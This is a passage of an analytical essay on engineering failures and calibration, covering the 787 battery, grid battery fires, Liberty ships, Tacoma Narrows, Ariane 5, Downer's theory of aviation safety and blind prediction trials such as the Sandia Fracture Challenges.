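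The first known test of the new design in service came on 14 January 2014, when a cell vented in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Narita. The other seven cells still produced a normal voltage, and the enclosure kept the electrolyte out of the cabin. By then the fleet had flown about 250,000 hours, roughly 200,000 of them since the Takamatsu failure. One venting in 200,000 hours is still 50 times Boeing's original estimate, although a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. There was therefore much stronger evidence that Boeing had reduced the harm from a failure than that it had made failures rare.

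Later evidence is sparse. AeroInside's *United B788 near Paris on Nov 13th 2017, main battery overheated* (2017) reports that the crew of a United Airlines 787 descending towards Paris received a warning that the main battery had overheated. Wandr.me's *The 787 battery incident you probably didn't hear about* adds that the NTSB does not necessarily track such events. Once the enclosure had made a venting cell less dangerous, people outside the industry had less reason to hear about one, so they cannot calculate how often the cells now fail.

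### Fires in grid batteries

Large batteries that store electricity for power networks provide far more experience. A typical installation consists of containers full of cells, with cooling, controls and fire protection. South Korea went from 30 such systems in 2013 to 947 in 2018. EPRI (2024), the American electricity industry's research institute, counted 30 failures worldwide in 2018 and 2019 that increased the risk to safety, 27 of them in South Korea. Utility Dive reports that an expert panel blamed poor installation and operating procedures, and missing or inadequate electrical protection and controls. Engineers who had learned only from the 787 might have concentrated on defects inside the cells and missed these problems.

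In April 2019 a battery container at the McMicken site in Surprise, Arizona, filled with smoke. Firefighters opened the door about three hours later, and the container exploded, injuring four of them. Investigators for the electricity company concluded that a defect in one cell had started a thermal runaway that spread through a whole rack. The cell manufacturer's investigators instead suspected that electrical arcing outside the cell had started it. The container's gas fire-suppression system could not stop the runaway, and flammable gas from the cells collected inside with no way out until the firefighters opened the door.

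The dispute over what heated the first cell had limited importance for safety, because whatever the cause, the container lacked barriers to keep the failure from spreading and ventilation to remove the gas. The designers had fitted a familiar kind of fire protection, which works against an ordinary fire but cannot stop cells from producing their own heat.

American engineers now test more directly whether a battery failure will spread. Under a method called UL 9540A, a laboratory forces one cell into thermal runaway and measures the gas and heat it releases, then repeats the test on a module, a complete unit and, if necessary, an installation. In a large-scale fire test, engineers set fire to an entire unit to see whether the units beside it ignite. In both kinds of test, engineers assume a severe failure and examine what follows, which avoids the main weakness of Boeing's nail test. The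 results still apply only to the equipment, spacing and conditions tested.

Two battery fires at Moss Landing in California show how much the layout matters. In September 2022 rainwater entered a container at the Elkhorn battery through a gap left by a badly installed shield and caused arcing. Alarms had sounded for two days, but nobody passed them on properly to the operator. The fire destroyed only one unit. In January 2025 a fire broke out at another company's neighbouring battery, whose racks were inside a former power-station building. It spread through much of the building, damaged more than half of its batteries and forced over a thousand people to leave their homes.

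### What the falling failure rate means

EPRI's *BESS Failure Incident Database* reports that failures of battery energy storage systems (BESS) per unit of installed capacity fell by 99% between 2018 and 2025. EPRI attributes the fall to manufacturers and operators using the lessons of early failures to improve designs and practices. Its earlier figure was a 97% fall by 2023. Over that period, EPRI counted 16 failures in 2018, 14 in 2019, 4 in 2020, 11 in 2021, 12 in 2022 and 15 in 2023. The yearly number was almost the same in 2023 as in 2018, while installed capacity grew about thirtyfold.

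If the failure rate per unit of capacity had stayed at its 2018 level, there would have been about 500 failures in 2023, so there was an important improvement. But the comparison overstates it in some ways. It starts during South Korea's crisis, and the yearly number of failures elsewhere rose from one or two in 2018–19 to as many as 15 in 2023. Installations have also become larger. If failures depend partly on the number of sites, because a team must design, assemble and connect each one, then building larger sites lowers the rate per unit of capacity without making any site safer.

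EPRI has also switched from dividing failures by power, in gigawatts, to dividing them by stored energy, in gigawatt-hours, as an earlier version of its page explains. Because newer systems tend to store more energy for the same power, the new measure probably falls faster. But many failures before 2018 or 2019 never reached the news, so better reporting since then could hide part of the improvement. The latest graph also includes 33 failures that EPRI knows about but has not made public, and the database leaves out home batteries.

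The decline is better established than its causes. EPRI and two partners had enough information to classify only 26 of the 81 failures recorded by May 2024. Faults in integrating, assembling and constructing the systems were the most common cause. Manufacturing faults were the least common, but a fire often destroys the evidence of a faulty cell. EPRI credits stricter product standards and factory audits with improving battery quality. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed. Auditors still find problems. Energy-Storage.news' *Growing need for BESS quality control, risk management strategies* cites a review by Clean Energy Associates in which 72% of manufacturing defects were at the system level, and 28% of those were in fire detection and suppression.

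Fewer failures also do not prove that engineers have become better at predicting them. Engineers could have learned from the fires and built safer systems while remaining just as overconfident about each new one. Forecasts of battery prices can be checked against the market every year, but EPRI's database records only what failed, not what the designers expected. The data do provide a sensible starting point. An engineer who claims that a new grid battery will be much safer than average can now say what the average is, which GS Yuasa could not do for batteries in airliners.

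This average covers mostly young systems. EPRI found that, where it knew a system's age, 72% of failures had happened during construction, commissioning or the first two years of operation. That figure alone does not show that batteries are less likely to fail after two years, because capacity was roughly doubling every year. In a fleet that doubles every year, three-quarters of the systems are less than two years old, so about 75% of failures would occur in the first two years even if age made no difference. The number of systems probably grew more slowly than capacity, so there may be some real excess of early failures.

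EPRI warns that the pattern may change as systems grow older. Cells, seals, cooling systems and connections all deteriorate with use, and a failure mechanism that takes ten years to develop would hardly appear in the present record. The severity of the worst fires is also hard to predict. The Elkhorn fire destroyed a single unit and the fire of January 2025 forced a neighbourhood to evacuate, but each counts as one failure. By the time many of today's batteries are ten years old, manufacturers will probably be selling different cells in different enclosures, and engineers will again have to decide how much of the old record applies.

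## Other failures and successes, and what case histories can show

In the Comet and 787 cases, engineers trusted a test that differed from real service. Three other well-documented failures followed a good service record. In each, some feature of the old design or its use had protected against a danger, and engineers changed that feature without realising that it gave this protection.

### Welded ships

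During the Second World War, American shipyards built 2,710 Liberty ships, plain cargo vessels with an expected life of five years. *Revisiting (Some of) the Lasting Impacts of the Liberty Ships*, by Harris, Grogg and colleagues, traces the design to a British steamer of 1879. The Americans chose it because it was old and reliable, but they replaced many of the rivets with welds.

In the winter of 1942–43, welded ships of several types began to crack, and one tanker broke in two at its dock in Oregon. *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships* (Williams and Ellinger, 1949) reports tests on steel from 48 damaged vessels. Most of the plates had met their specifications, which covered the steel's strength and stretch under a slow, steady pull but not how it behaved in the cold at a notch, such as the sharp corner of a hatch. To measure this, the researchers swung a pendulum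 into small notched bars and recorded the energy needed to break them. At the temperatures at which the ships had failed, the thinner plates in which a fracture had started absorbed an average of 5.9 foot-pounds, compared with 12.2 for those in which a fracture had stopped.

A crack is itself a sharp notch, so in brittle steel it can keep running once it has started. In a riveted hull, a crack tended to stop at the seam because the next plate was a separate piece of steel, whereas in a welded hull it could continue into the next plate. According to the welding research organisation TWI, the steel in the Oregon tanker was of a quality known to be acceptable for riveted ships. That knowledge was sound, but it depended on the rivets, which had been stopping cracks as well as holding the plates together.

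Shipyards then cut long slots in the hulls and covered them with riveted straps. Williams and Ellinger found these straps "very effective" at limiting fractures, and shipyards were using them before anyone fully understood the metallurgy. The straps' success is stronger evidence than the broken plates alone, because it shows what happened when builders restored the missing feature. It is not conclusive, however. Docs Populi's *In defense of Henry J. Kaiser's WWII ship quality* points out that steelmaking was improving too.

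People at the time suspected that inexperienced welders had caused the fractures. TWI reports that half the fractures in one class of tanker did start in welds away from any awkward design detail. Bad welding can explain why a crack started, but not why it spread across a whole ship.

### The Tacoma Narrows bridge

Wind had been destroying suspension bridges since at least 1818. John Roebling, who designed the Brooklyn Bridge, studied those failures and stiffened his decks with trusses and diagonal cables. *The 30-year failure cycle*, by the forensic engineer Sean Brady, describes how this success led later designers to forget the danger. By the 1930s they were leaving out the stiffening and making decks narrower and lighter. The George Washington Bridge of 1931 weighed 31,000 pounds per foot of deck. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State weighed less than 6,000, and its span was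 72 times its width. It collapsed in 1940 in a wind of 42 miles per hour.

Griggs (2022), in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*, quotes the federal inquiry's finding that the bridge could safely resist "all static forces, including wind". Designers had calculated the effect of a steady wind. But a light, flexible deck moves in the wind, and its movement changes the air's force on it. If the air adds more energy with each swing than the structure can absorb, the swings grow.

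Engineers knew that wind had wrecked shorter, lighter bridges but, according to Excell in *This week in 1941*, they had not realised that the same forces could affect one of this size. They relied on the good record of large bridges and dismissed the bad record of small ones, although the new bridge was closer to the small ones in weight and stiffness.

They also had more recent warnings. Several suspension bridges of the 1930s moved unexpectedly, and engineers added cables to steady them. Henry Petroski, an engineer who wrote widely about failure, notes in American Scientist (2004) that the engineers could not agree on where to run the cables because they did not fully understand the motion.

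### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 39 seconds into its first launch sequence on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units ran practically the same software as those of the successful Ariane 4. The inquiry's findings, in Lions (1996), *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, allow an unusually complete reconstruction:

1. Part of the software aligned the guidance unit before launch. It served no purpose in flight, but it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. On Ariane 4 this allowed a quick restart if the countdown stopped late, which had been useful once, in 1989.
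2. The program calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal speed and stored it in a space that could hold no number above 32,767.
3. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. The value became too large, and the unit shut itself down as its specification required.
4. The backup unit ran the same software and had already shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier.
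5. The main computer read an error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had considered this kind of error. They identified seven values that might become too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they judged, correctly for Ariane 4, that these values were physically limited or had a large margin.

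Engineers knew Ariane 5's new flight path and could have found the fault in a test by feeding simulated flight data into the unit. But the project partners had agreed to leave that flight path out of the unit's specification. In 1992 they also decided to use software models instead of the real units in the full flight simulations, partly because they considered the units already qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the guidance software with the real flight path and reproduced the failure.

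### Does success wear away safety margins?

Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker looked for a common pattern in such failures. In a 1977 paper on 143 structural accidents, they picked out several bridges of well-established types. They concluded that these bridges fell because of "the unwitting introduction of a new type of behaviour", not because the designers had neglected the accepted rules. A factor that hardly mattered in early, smaller bridges became decisive as designers extended the form. The table follows Brady's summary.

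| Year | Bridge | Type | What caused the failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee, Britain | Cast-iron girders with wrought-iron ties | Sideways buckling, made worse by ties meant to add strength |
| 1879 | Tay, Britain | Truss | Wind load, among other factors |
| 1907 | Quebec, Canada | Cantilever | Buckling of members in compression |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows, United States | Suspension | Oscillation in the wind |
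| 1970 | Milford Haven, Britain, and West Gate, Australia | Steel box girder | Buckling of plates with slight distortions and welding stresses |

The Dee bridge fits the argument well, because the inspector who passed it virtually admitted that he did so because so many similar bridges seemed successful. The Tay bridge is a weaker example. None of its spans was longer than engineers were used to, and its designer had assumed barely a fifth of the wind force it may have met. The head of the inquiry called it badly designed, built and maintained, which suggests poor engineering more than the innocent extension of a good method.

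Petroski (2016) adds a psychological explanation in *"Good Enough" Bridges Aren't Good Enough*. He argues that long success makes engineers relax, so they design less conservatively, inspect more casually and attempt longer spans. The shrinking decks of the 1930s show that margins fell after a run of success, but they do not prove that complacency was the cause. Engineers who understand a structure better can rightly use less material, and a margin that protects against an unknown danger is hard to distinguish from waste. More detailed analysis may not help them tell the difference. In *Failed Bridges*, a review of a survey by the engineer Joachim Scheer, The Happy Pontist (2010) quotes Scheer's view that better calculation would have prevented hardly any of the failures, because designers had never considered certain possibilities.

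Sibly and Walker also noticed that the failures came about 30 years apart, with gaps of 32, 28, 33 and 30 years. They suggested that one generation of engineers might not pass on its knowledge to the next, but offered the timing only as "a point for discussion". If the three middle failures had fallen at random between 1847 and 1970, all four gaps would be between 28 and 33 years only about once in 4,000 tries. But Sibly and Walker chose their cases from a much longer list. If just 30 accidents between those dates were serious enough to qualify, there would be 4,060 ways to choose three, and about one of those sets should be as regular as theirs by chance.

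Predictions are a better test. In 1993 Petroski predicted that a major cable-stayed bridge, whose deck hangs from straight cables fixed to towers, would fail around 2000. By late 2004 no completed bridge of this kind had failed catastrophically. He then cited two footbridges as the failure instead. One in Paris closed in 1999 and the Millennium Bridge in London closed in 2000, both because they swayed alarmingly. Their designers had not allowed for the sideways push of people walking. When the decks moved, people fell into step to keep their balance and made the movement worse. The swaying is a good example of a new type of behaviour, but Petroski had predicted the collapse of a different kind of bridge.

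After a motorway bridge collapsed in Minneapolis in 2007, Discover's *The Man Who Predicted the Bridge Collapse* suggested that it might be the expected failure, seven years late. According to Brady, Petroski argued that the collapse did not fit the cycle, because undersized connecting plates had caused it. In 2016, however, he used it as an example of the cycle. The theory has not passed a test if it can accommodate all these outcomes. The next test, which Petroski set for about 2030, will mean little unless someone states beforehand what type of bridge and what kind of failure would count.

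### Bold designs that stood

Engineers have also succeeded with unfamiliar materials and designs. James Eads used steel, then a new material, for the arches of his bridge at St Louis, which was still standing in 2014, when it was 140 years old. It cost at least twice as much as a merely adequate bridge would have. After the Tay disaster, John Fowler and Benjamin Baker built a massive cantilever bridge over the Firth of Forth, although that form was then relatively unfamiliar.

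The Forth Bridge's success encouraged engineers elsewhere to copy it. The Quebec Bridge, a cantilever with a main span only about 6% longer, fell during construction and killed 75 of the 86 workers present. An inquiry found that its builders had been disorganised and had not taken the size of the structure seriously enough. The chief consulting engineer had never visited the site. The Quebec Bridge failed although it departed only slightly from a proven design, while the bridge at St Louis departed much further and succeeded, so the apparent size of a departure is an unreliable guide to its danger.

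Cable-stayed bridges may have escaped Petroski's prediction because engineers responded to early trouble. At the Dongting Lake Bridge in China, wind shook the cables by as much as four feet. Engineers fitted a damper to one cable, which stayed still while its neighbours swayed, so they fitted dampers to the rest. Petroski warned that such repairs could create false confidence while the underlying motion remained poorly understood. But the engineers could test the damper without a full theory, because the swaying was visible and not yet dangerous, and they had untreated cables for comparison.

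### Why airliners are safe, according to Downer

John Downer, whose account of rare failures appeared earlier, offers the most ambitious theory of when engineers' experience carries over. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) starts with a puzzle about regulators' predictions that critical aircraft systems will fail less than once in a billion hours. No test could show this, yet the records of thousands of aircraft flown for years have usually been consistent with the predictions.

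The official explanation is that manufacturers test parts and then calculate the benefit of having spares. If each of two independent units has a one in 10,000 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is one in 100 million. But if 1% of failures disable both units together, the chance of losing both is about one in a million, a hundred times higher. Engineers would have to know how often failures share a cause, and they cannot test for that at such low rates either. Ariane 5's two guidance units shared the same fault, so the second gave no protection.

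Tests of individual parts also face the problem of relevance. To certify an engine, technicians fire dead birds into it from a cannon. They use freshly killed birds because thawed ones have lost moisture, but experts still dispute the right species, number and speed. Downer (2019) explains in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse* that more care cannot remove this problem, because the number of conditions that might matter is potentially unlimited and testers can control only some of them. They choose which ones to control using a theory of what matters, and that theory may contain the same mistake as the design.

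Downer (2010), *Anatomy of a Disaster*, calls a failure caused by a reasonable belief that turns out to be wrong an "epistemic accident". His main example is a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its cabin over Hawaii in 1988, killing a flight attendant. Boeing had divided the skin into small panels with straps between them, so that a tear would open one panel and release the pressure safely. But salt water had entered between poorly bonded sheets of metal, and corrosion and fatigue had weakened a large area. The designers had never tested that combination. Their belief that the straps would contain a tear was wrong, even if inspectors should have found the cracks. The official investigators did criticise the airline's maintenance.

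If tests cannot establish such high reliability, something else must explain it. Downer proposes that regulators really judge a new airliner by the record of its predecessors. He identifies three conditions that make this possible:

- **A long service record.** Airliners fly so many hours that even rare dangers eventually appear.
- **The study of failures.** Investigators find out what went wrong, and manufacturers correct the design. Constant calls this "recursive practice".
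- **Design stability.** Manufacturers change proven designs slowly, so the old record and its detailed lessons still apply.

Regulators need only a relevant record and a stable design to predict reliability, but manufacturers improve it by studying failures. The lessons are often as specific as how a certain pattern of rivets behaves in salty air, so Downer thinks anyone who adopts a fundamentally different design must start almost from the beginning.

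Downer treats Concorde as the exception within aviation. It flew at twice the speed of other airliners and needed a new wing shape, heat-resistant alloys and unusual landing gear. Only 14 entered service. They made about 50,000 flights and had one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than conventional airliners, but one crash is too little evidence for so firm a figure. Even if Concorde's true rate had been one crash in a million flights, it would have had about a 5% chance of crashing at least once. The record better supports his other point, that 27 years of service had produced too few flights to show that regulators were right.

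Nuclear reactors also fail to meet Downer's conditions. There were about 400 in 2011, and even reactors of the same type differed from site to site. If all 400 had run for 55 years without an accident, the 3/T rule would show only that accidents happened less than about once in 7,300 reactor-years. Downer cites estimates of one serious meltdown every 1,300 to 3,600 reactor-years, a far higher rate than official assessments predicted. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts stressed that other plants had different designs. Downer replies that if this makes the accidents irrelevant, the accident-free years would be irrelevant for the same reason. He recommends that governments study and prepare for the consequences of meltdowns instead of relying on calculations that they will not happen.

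### Testing Downer's account

Vincenti and Constant take a more favourable view of engineering knowledge. Vincenti argues that engineers seek what is useful more than what is true, so philosophical doubts rarely stop them. Constant observes that "most of our stuff works most of the time", and Downer agrees that this is true of most technology. The two sides disagree much less once the required failure rate is specified, because an uncertainty that hardly matters for a phone can account for most of the risk in a system allowed to fail only once in a billion hours. Neither side specifies the failure rate at which one view should replace the other.

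The 787's fuselage is a harder test of the idea that airliner safety depends on design stability. Boeing made it largely from composites (fibres set in plastic) instead of aluminium, which looks like a serious departure from earlier designs. Downer answers that air forces had used composites for decades before manufacturers put them into airliners, even though composites would have saved fuel. He argues that this military use served as an unofficial test programme, and says the same of fly-by-wire controls.

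One difficulty with this answer is that military aircraft differ from airliners in how they fly and in the risks their operators accept, so their record has the same problem of relevance as the industrial record behind the 787's battery cells.

The other difficulty is deciding what counts as stable. Downer mentions Slayton and Spinardi's finding that many aviation engineers regarded the move to composites as radical, but he treats this as a sign of how conservative those engineers are. If a successful change can count as stable and an unsuccessful one as radical, no result could contradict the theory. A fair test would require independent judges to classify each change before anyone knew how it turned out.

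Ariane 5 shows that design stability can also mislead engineers, because a service record remains a reliable guide only if the conditions of use are stable too. Lions presumed that the engineers had kept the useless alignment function because they thought it unwise to change software that worked, but the flight path had changed.

Downer's theory still explains why two industries with similar rules can deserve different levels of trust. But it rests on comparing a few industries that differ in many ways besides design stability. In aviation, for example, airlines lose customers after crashes, and manufacturers can ground and modify a whole fleet. Downer therefore cannot show from these cases how much of aviation's safety comes from design stability.

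### What collections of failures leave out

Most of these studies start from failures, which can make an ordinary feature look like a warning sign. Suppose one novel design in 100 fails, and investigators find schedule pressure in 90% of the failures. If half of the successful projects were equally rushed, a rushed project has only a 1.8% chance of failing. If only 5% of the successful projects were, the chance is 15%. Investigators who study only failures cannot tell which figure is closer to the truth. *Analysis of Structural Failures* (Blockley, 1977) rated 23 major accidents for their likely causes and compared them with just one existing structure.

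Famous failures may also be unlike ordinary ones. Engineers Ireland's *Why do bridges fail* discusses a database of 503 American bridge failures, in which the average age at failure was 52.5 years and only eight bridges failed during construction. Three of the six bridges in Sibly and Walker's pattern fell during construction. The database has its own bias, since New York State ran it and probably reported its failures more diligently than other states did.

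Whether a case counts as a failure depends on the standard. The official inquiry into welded wartime ships covered 4,694 vessels. TWI reports that 970 of them, about one in five, had fractures, but according to Docs Populi 25 had a complete fracture, about one in 190. An engineer concerned with sound hulls would call this record bad, while a wartime planner who needed thousands of cargo ships quickly could reasonably call it a success.

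Hindsight also makes case histories hard to interpret. In the 1970s the sociologist Barry Turner found that disasters usually followed ignored warnings. Downer objects that complex systems constantly produce small irregularities, and that often only the accident reveals which ones mattered. The Golden Gate Bridge, for example, also moved in the wind in the 1930s, and it is still standing. But this objection does not excuse every missed warning. Engineers were already adding cables to other suspension bridges before Tacoma Narrows fell, so they had recognised a problem. Documents and actions from before an accident are much better evidence of what people could have known than their later explanations.

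A fair study would start with a complete list of designs, such as every bridge built in a given century that set a record span for its type. Researchers would define failure in advance and follow each design for a comparable period, counting near misses and successes as well as failures. People who did not know the outcomes would rate how new each design was, using only documents written before it entered service.

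Such a study would also need many cases. If 10% of conventional designs and 20% of novel ones failed, researchers would need about 200 of each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates were 1% and 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 of each. Few technologies have produced that many distinct designs, which helps explain why writers rely on famous examples.

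A single well-understood case can disprove a general rule, so some lessons do not depend on a fair sample. Quebec disproves the rule that a small extension of a successful design is safe, and Ariane 5 disproves the rule that a component with a good record will remain reliable if nobody alters it. Experiments and simulations can also establish a failure mechanism, as the pendulum tests and the rerun of the Ariane software did, but they cannot show how common such mechanisms are.

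The rivets, the stiffening trusses and Ariane 4's slower gain in horizontal speed suggest that before engineers remove a feature or change its surroundings, they can usefully ask what else it might have been doing. Nobody knows how often the answer would reveal a danger, since people rarely write about removals that did no harm. But asking takes little effort, and it could prevent the loss of a ship or rocket.

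Case histories are least informative about calibration. An inquiry can often establish what engineers decided, but it seldom finds a record of how confident they were, and they may misremember it after the accident. When a design succeeds, usually nobody asks how confident they were. To find out how often confident engineers are right, researchers have to collect their predictions before the outcome is known and keep the correct ones as well as the mistakes.

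## Blind prediction trials of engineers

A blind prediction is one that an engineer records before she knows the outcome, so she cannot adjust it afterwards. If she also records her confidence, others can check her calibration. Trial organisers who choose the case in advance and publish every entry also avoid the bias of studies that start from famous failures.

Blind predictions are rare. Van and Barends, in *General Report of Technical Session 3B*, reviewed papers that compared calculations with measurements from tunnels, foundations and other groundworks. In almost all of them, the engineers did the calculation after the measurement. Even for these calculations, Van and Barends were satisfied with results within 10% to 50% of the measured values.

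A test embankment at Ballina in Australia sank 1.52 metres at its centre in about three years. In 2016, 28 groups predicted its behaviour without knowing the outcome, and most of their figures for settlement were too low. Barron, Rouainia and Charlton (2022), in *Numerical prediction of the Ballina test embankment using an advanced constitutive model*, calculated 1.518 metres. They took most of their soil properties from laboratory and field tests, so the match may reflect a good model, but they already had the measured settlement and advice drawn from other people's mistakes.

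### Seven engineers and one embankment

The best-known trial took place in the mid-1970s on an embankment built over soft clay near Boston. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned to pile more earth on it until the clay gave way. They gave engineers soil test results and measurements of how the embankment had behaved so far, and asked how much extra height would make it fail. Mary Hynes and Erik Vanmarcke analysed the answers of seven internationally known specialists. Each specialist gave a best estimate and a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true value.

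The clay failed under almost 19 feet of extra fill. If the specialists had been well calibrated, three or four of the seven ranges should have contained this figure, but none did.

If each engineer was well calibrated and had a 50% chance of missing, the chance that all seven would miss was 1 in 128, assuming their errors were independent. But they were predicting the same event from the same data, so one unusual feature of the clay could have misled them all. If their errors had been identical, the chance of seven misses would have been 50%. The evidence of overconfidence is therefore weaker than the figure of 1 in 128 suggests. Predictions for seven different embankments would have been a better test than seven engineers' predictions for the same one.

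The result fits a wider pattern. Gregory Baecher's *2021 Terzaghi Lecture* (2023), on risk in ground engineering, concludes from psychological research that experts are "systematically overconfident in reporting uncertainty". Engineers had been building embankments on clay for generations, so a new technology cannot explain why the specialists' ranges were too narrow.

### Soft clay at Ballina

The Ballina trials arose because engineers building a nearby road had often predicted settlement badly. According to the Australian Geomechanics Society's *Insights from the Ballina bypass prediction exercise*, the engineers overcame this by watching the ground during construction and changing their plans, but at a cost. Researchers then built a test embankment, studied the clay beneath it in unusual detail and invited engineers from around the world to predict its behaviour.

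In a second trial on the same clay, the researchers loaded a shallow foundation until the ground failed. They received 50 entries from 13 countries. *Insights from a shallow foundation load-settlement prediction exercise* (Doherty, Gourvenec and Gaone, 2017) reports that the predicted failure loads differed by a factor of more than ten, and the predicted settlements by a factor of more than a hundred. At least one entrant must therefore have been wrong about the failure load by a factor of more than three (the square root of ten), and at least one about the settlement by a factor of more than ten.

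Even the average and median predictions were well away from the measured values. Averaging cancels errors in different directions but leaves errors that everyone shares. In the embankment trial, for example, entrants tended to overestimate the clay's permeability to water by a factor of about ten.

Experience does not seem to have brought the entrants' predictions closer together. The embankment trial's organisers were surprised by how subjective the choice of soil properties was, even with excellent test data. Some practising engineers relied on experience and rules of thumb, which added to the spread of the predictions. This does not show that experienced engineers were less accurate than beginners, which would require separate scores for the two groups.

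### Predicting how metal tears

Soil is hard to predict because it varies from place to place, whereas metal specimens cut from one plate are much more alike. Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research centre, used such specimens in a series of trials called the Sandia Fracture Challenges. Volunteer teams received drawings of an unfamiliar shape and test data on the metal, and had several months to predict how a specimen of that shape would tear when a machine pulled it apart.

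Boyce, Kramer and colleagues (2014) explain in *The Sandia Fracture Challenge* that developers of a calculation method usually test it on cases with known answers, which does not establish whether it can predict. In the first round, Sandia issued the challenge before it broke the specimens, so even the experimenters could not give the answer away. The first two rounds used conventionally made metal, and the third used 3D-printed steel.

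| Round | Metal | Teams | Did the shape allow two competing crack paths? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (2012) | Stainless steel plate | 13 | Yes | "Striking lack of consistency" between teams |
| Second | Titanium alloy sheet | 14 | Yes | 7 teams predicted the peak force, and 5 of those the crack path |
| Third (2017) | 3D-printed stainless steel | 21 | No | All 21 teams predicted the crack path |

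Kramer, Bosiljevec and colleagues report the second-round results in *The Second Sandia Fracture Challenge*, where they counted a prediction as successful if it was within 10% of the experimental range. Kramer, Boyce and colleagues (2019) report the third-round results in *The third Sandia fracture challenge*.

The teams did best on the third task, which used the newest material, but this is weak evidence that their skills transferred well, because the task was easier in some ways. All 19 specimens that Sandia broke failed along the same path, whereas the earlier shapes had been close to the point where failure switches from one path to another. The teams could also learn from the reports on earlier rounds. The first round was also a poor test of how well teams predict familiar materials, because Sandia had deliberately chosen a steel that entrants probably did not know.

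Teams also received more test data in the third round than in the first. In the first, they received results from four tests in which Sandia pulled plain bars apart and three that measured resistance to cracking. In the third, they received results from 56 plain bars and 23 notched ones, all printed together with the challenge specimens. The measured properties of these bars were very different from those the commercial supplier had reported. Because the teams had these results, they did not have to guess the properties of printed steel from experience with ordinary steel, although they still had to transfer their methods to it. An engineer starting a real project may not have such data.

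### Three kinds of error in the printed steel trial

Readers can use the published entries to separate an error in the central estimate from disagreement between teams and from badly chosen ranges. Sandia asked each team to predict the force on the specimen at four points as it stretched, and one team answered for only the first two. Ten teams also gave complete ranges, from the 20th to the 80th percentile, for the variation between specimens. A range that describes the specimens well should contain their average force.

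| Stretch (mm) | Average measured force (kilonewtons) | Median prediction | Lowest and highest predictions | Teams within 10% of the average | Ranges containing the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.88 | 7.89 | 7.47–9.38 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 10 |
| 0.50 | 8.16 | 8.03 | 4.76–9.95 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| 0.75 | 8.20 | 7.49 | 0.58–9.45 | 11 of 20 | 2 of 10 |
| 1.00 | 6.54 | 4.64 | 0.03–8.96 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 10 |

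The median prediction was almost perfect at first, while the metal was only stretching. As the specimens began to tear, most teams predicted damage too early, and by the last point the median was 29% too low. The teams also disagreed more and more. Some expected the specimen to have lost nearly all its strength, while others expected it to carry more force than it did.

Only 10 of the 40 ranges contained the average, although three others missed it by less than 0.01 kilonewtons. Yet 29 were wider than the real spread between specimens. Most teams had allowed for enough variation in the metal, but not for the possibility that their model was wrong. GS Yuasa's estimate for the 787 battery similarly left out the uncertainty about whether the service record was relevant.

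Kramer and colleagues found that teams with more complex ways of calculating uncertainty did not necessarily produce better ranges, because the central prediction mattered more. The two most successful teams solved the equations differently, but both had fitted their models carefully to the test data.

Some lessons about method also failed to carry over from one round to the next. In the second round, successful teams tended to model the grips realistically and use data on how the metal behaves in shear, when parts of it slide past each other. In the third round, neither made much difference.

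Ordinary mistakes caused some of the prediction errors. Six of the 21 teams found mistakes after seeing the results. One had set up its model so that the specimen could twist, and another had read strains from the wrong place. Some teams admitted checking their work less thoroughly because nothing depended on it. Engineers may therefore do better in real projects than in trials, although real projects also bring deadlines and commercial pressure.

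### Where the new material might have mattered

Printed metal has small voids and a rough surface, and can hold internal stresses from the heating and cooling during printing. Most teams ignored these features and treated the steel like ordinary metal. They could still predict the overall force because the large holes in the specimen concentrated the stress so strongly that the small defects hardly mattered. Voids and roughness had much more influence on when the plain bars from the same print run broke, which had no large holes. The same teams might have done worse if Sandia had asked them to predict the behavior of a plain, slender part.

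The new material may have had more effect on local strain, which is how much the metal stretches at a given point. Early in the test, the metal at one point on the surface compressed slightly, although the machine was pulling the specimen apart and every team had predicted stretching there. Locked-in stress or roughness might explain this, but the strains were close to the limit of what the cameras could measure. Later in the test, the teams' predicted ranges for strain were generally too narrow, perhaps because the teams had left out the rough surface. The earlier rounds did not measure local strain, so nobody can say whether teams would have predicted it better in conventional metal.

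A more recent trial, the Damage Mechanics Challenge, used a notched beam of 3D-printed gypsum, and at least two teams have published good results. *Calibration and Validation of a Phase-Field Model of Brittle Fracture* (2024) reports a blind prediction of the peak force that was 2.5% too low, and a prediction of how far the beam would bend at peak force that was 13% too high. *Damage Mechanics Challenge* (2024), by a team that used the same general type of model, reports "remarkable agreement" with four repeated experiments. These results show that engineers can make accurate blind predictions for a printed material when they have suitable test data. But each team was describing its own entry, and teams that did badly have less reason to publish, so the two papers are weak evidence of how well a typical entrant did.

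### Does novelty make predictions worse?

These trials do not show that engineers predict less accurately when a technology is new. The difficulty of the physical process seems to have mattered more than the age of the technology. The central estimates were poor for foundations on clay, one of the oldest problems in engineering, and excellent for printed steel until it began to tear. Engineers also disagreed more where the central estimates were poor. The ranges they gave were unreliable in both the MIT trial and the third Sandia trial.

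This shows that engineers can be badly wrong, and overconfident, about familiar things. It doesn't prove that novelty is harmless, because clay and steel differ in too many ways. But anyone who blames novelty for a failure needs to know how often engineers are wrong about familiar things. Suppose that engineers' 90% ranges miss the true value 40% of the time on familiar designs and 50% of the time on new ones. Novelty would then account for only ten of the 50 percentage points, but someone who studied only the new designs would find five times as many misses as the engineers expected and might blame novelty for all of them.

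Measuring the difference would require the same engineers to predict both kinds of case. Kramer and colleagues suggest making the same shape in printed and conventional steel and running the same supporting tests on each. They want to learn which details of the printed metal a model needs to include, but organisers could also use such an experiment to compare engineers' calibration on the two materials.

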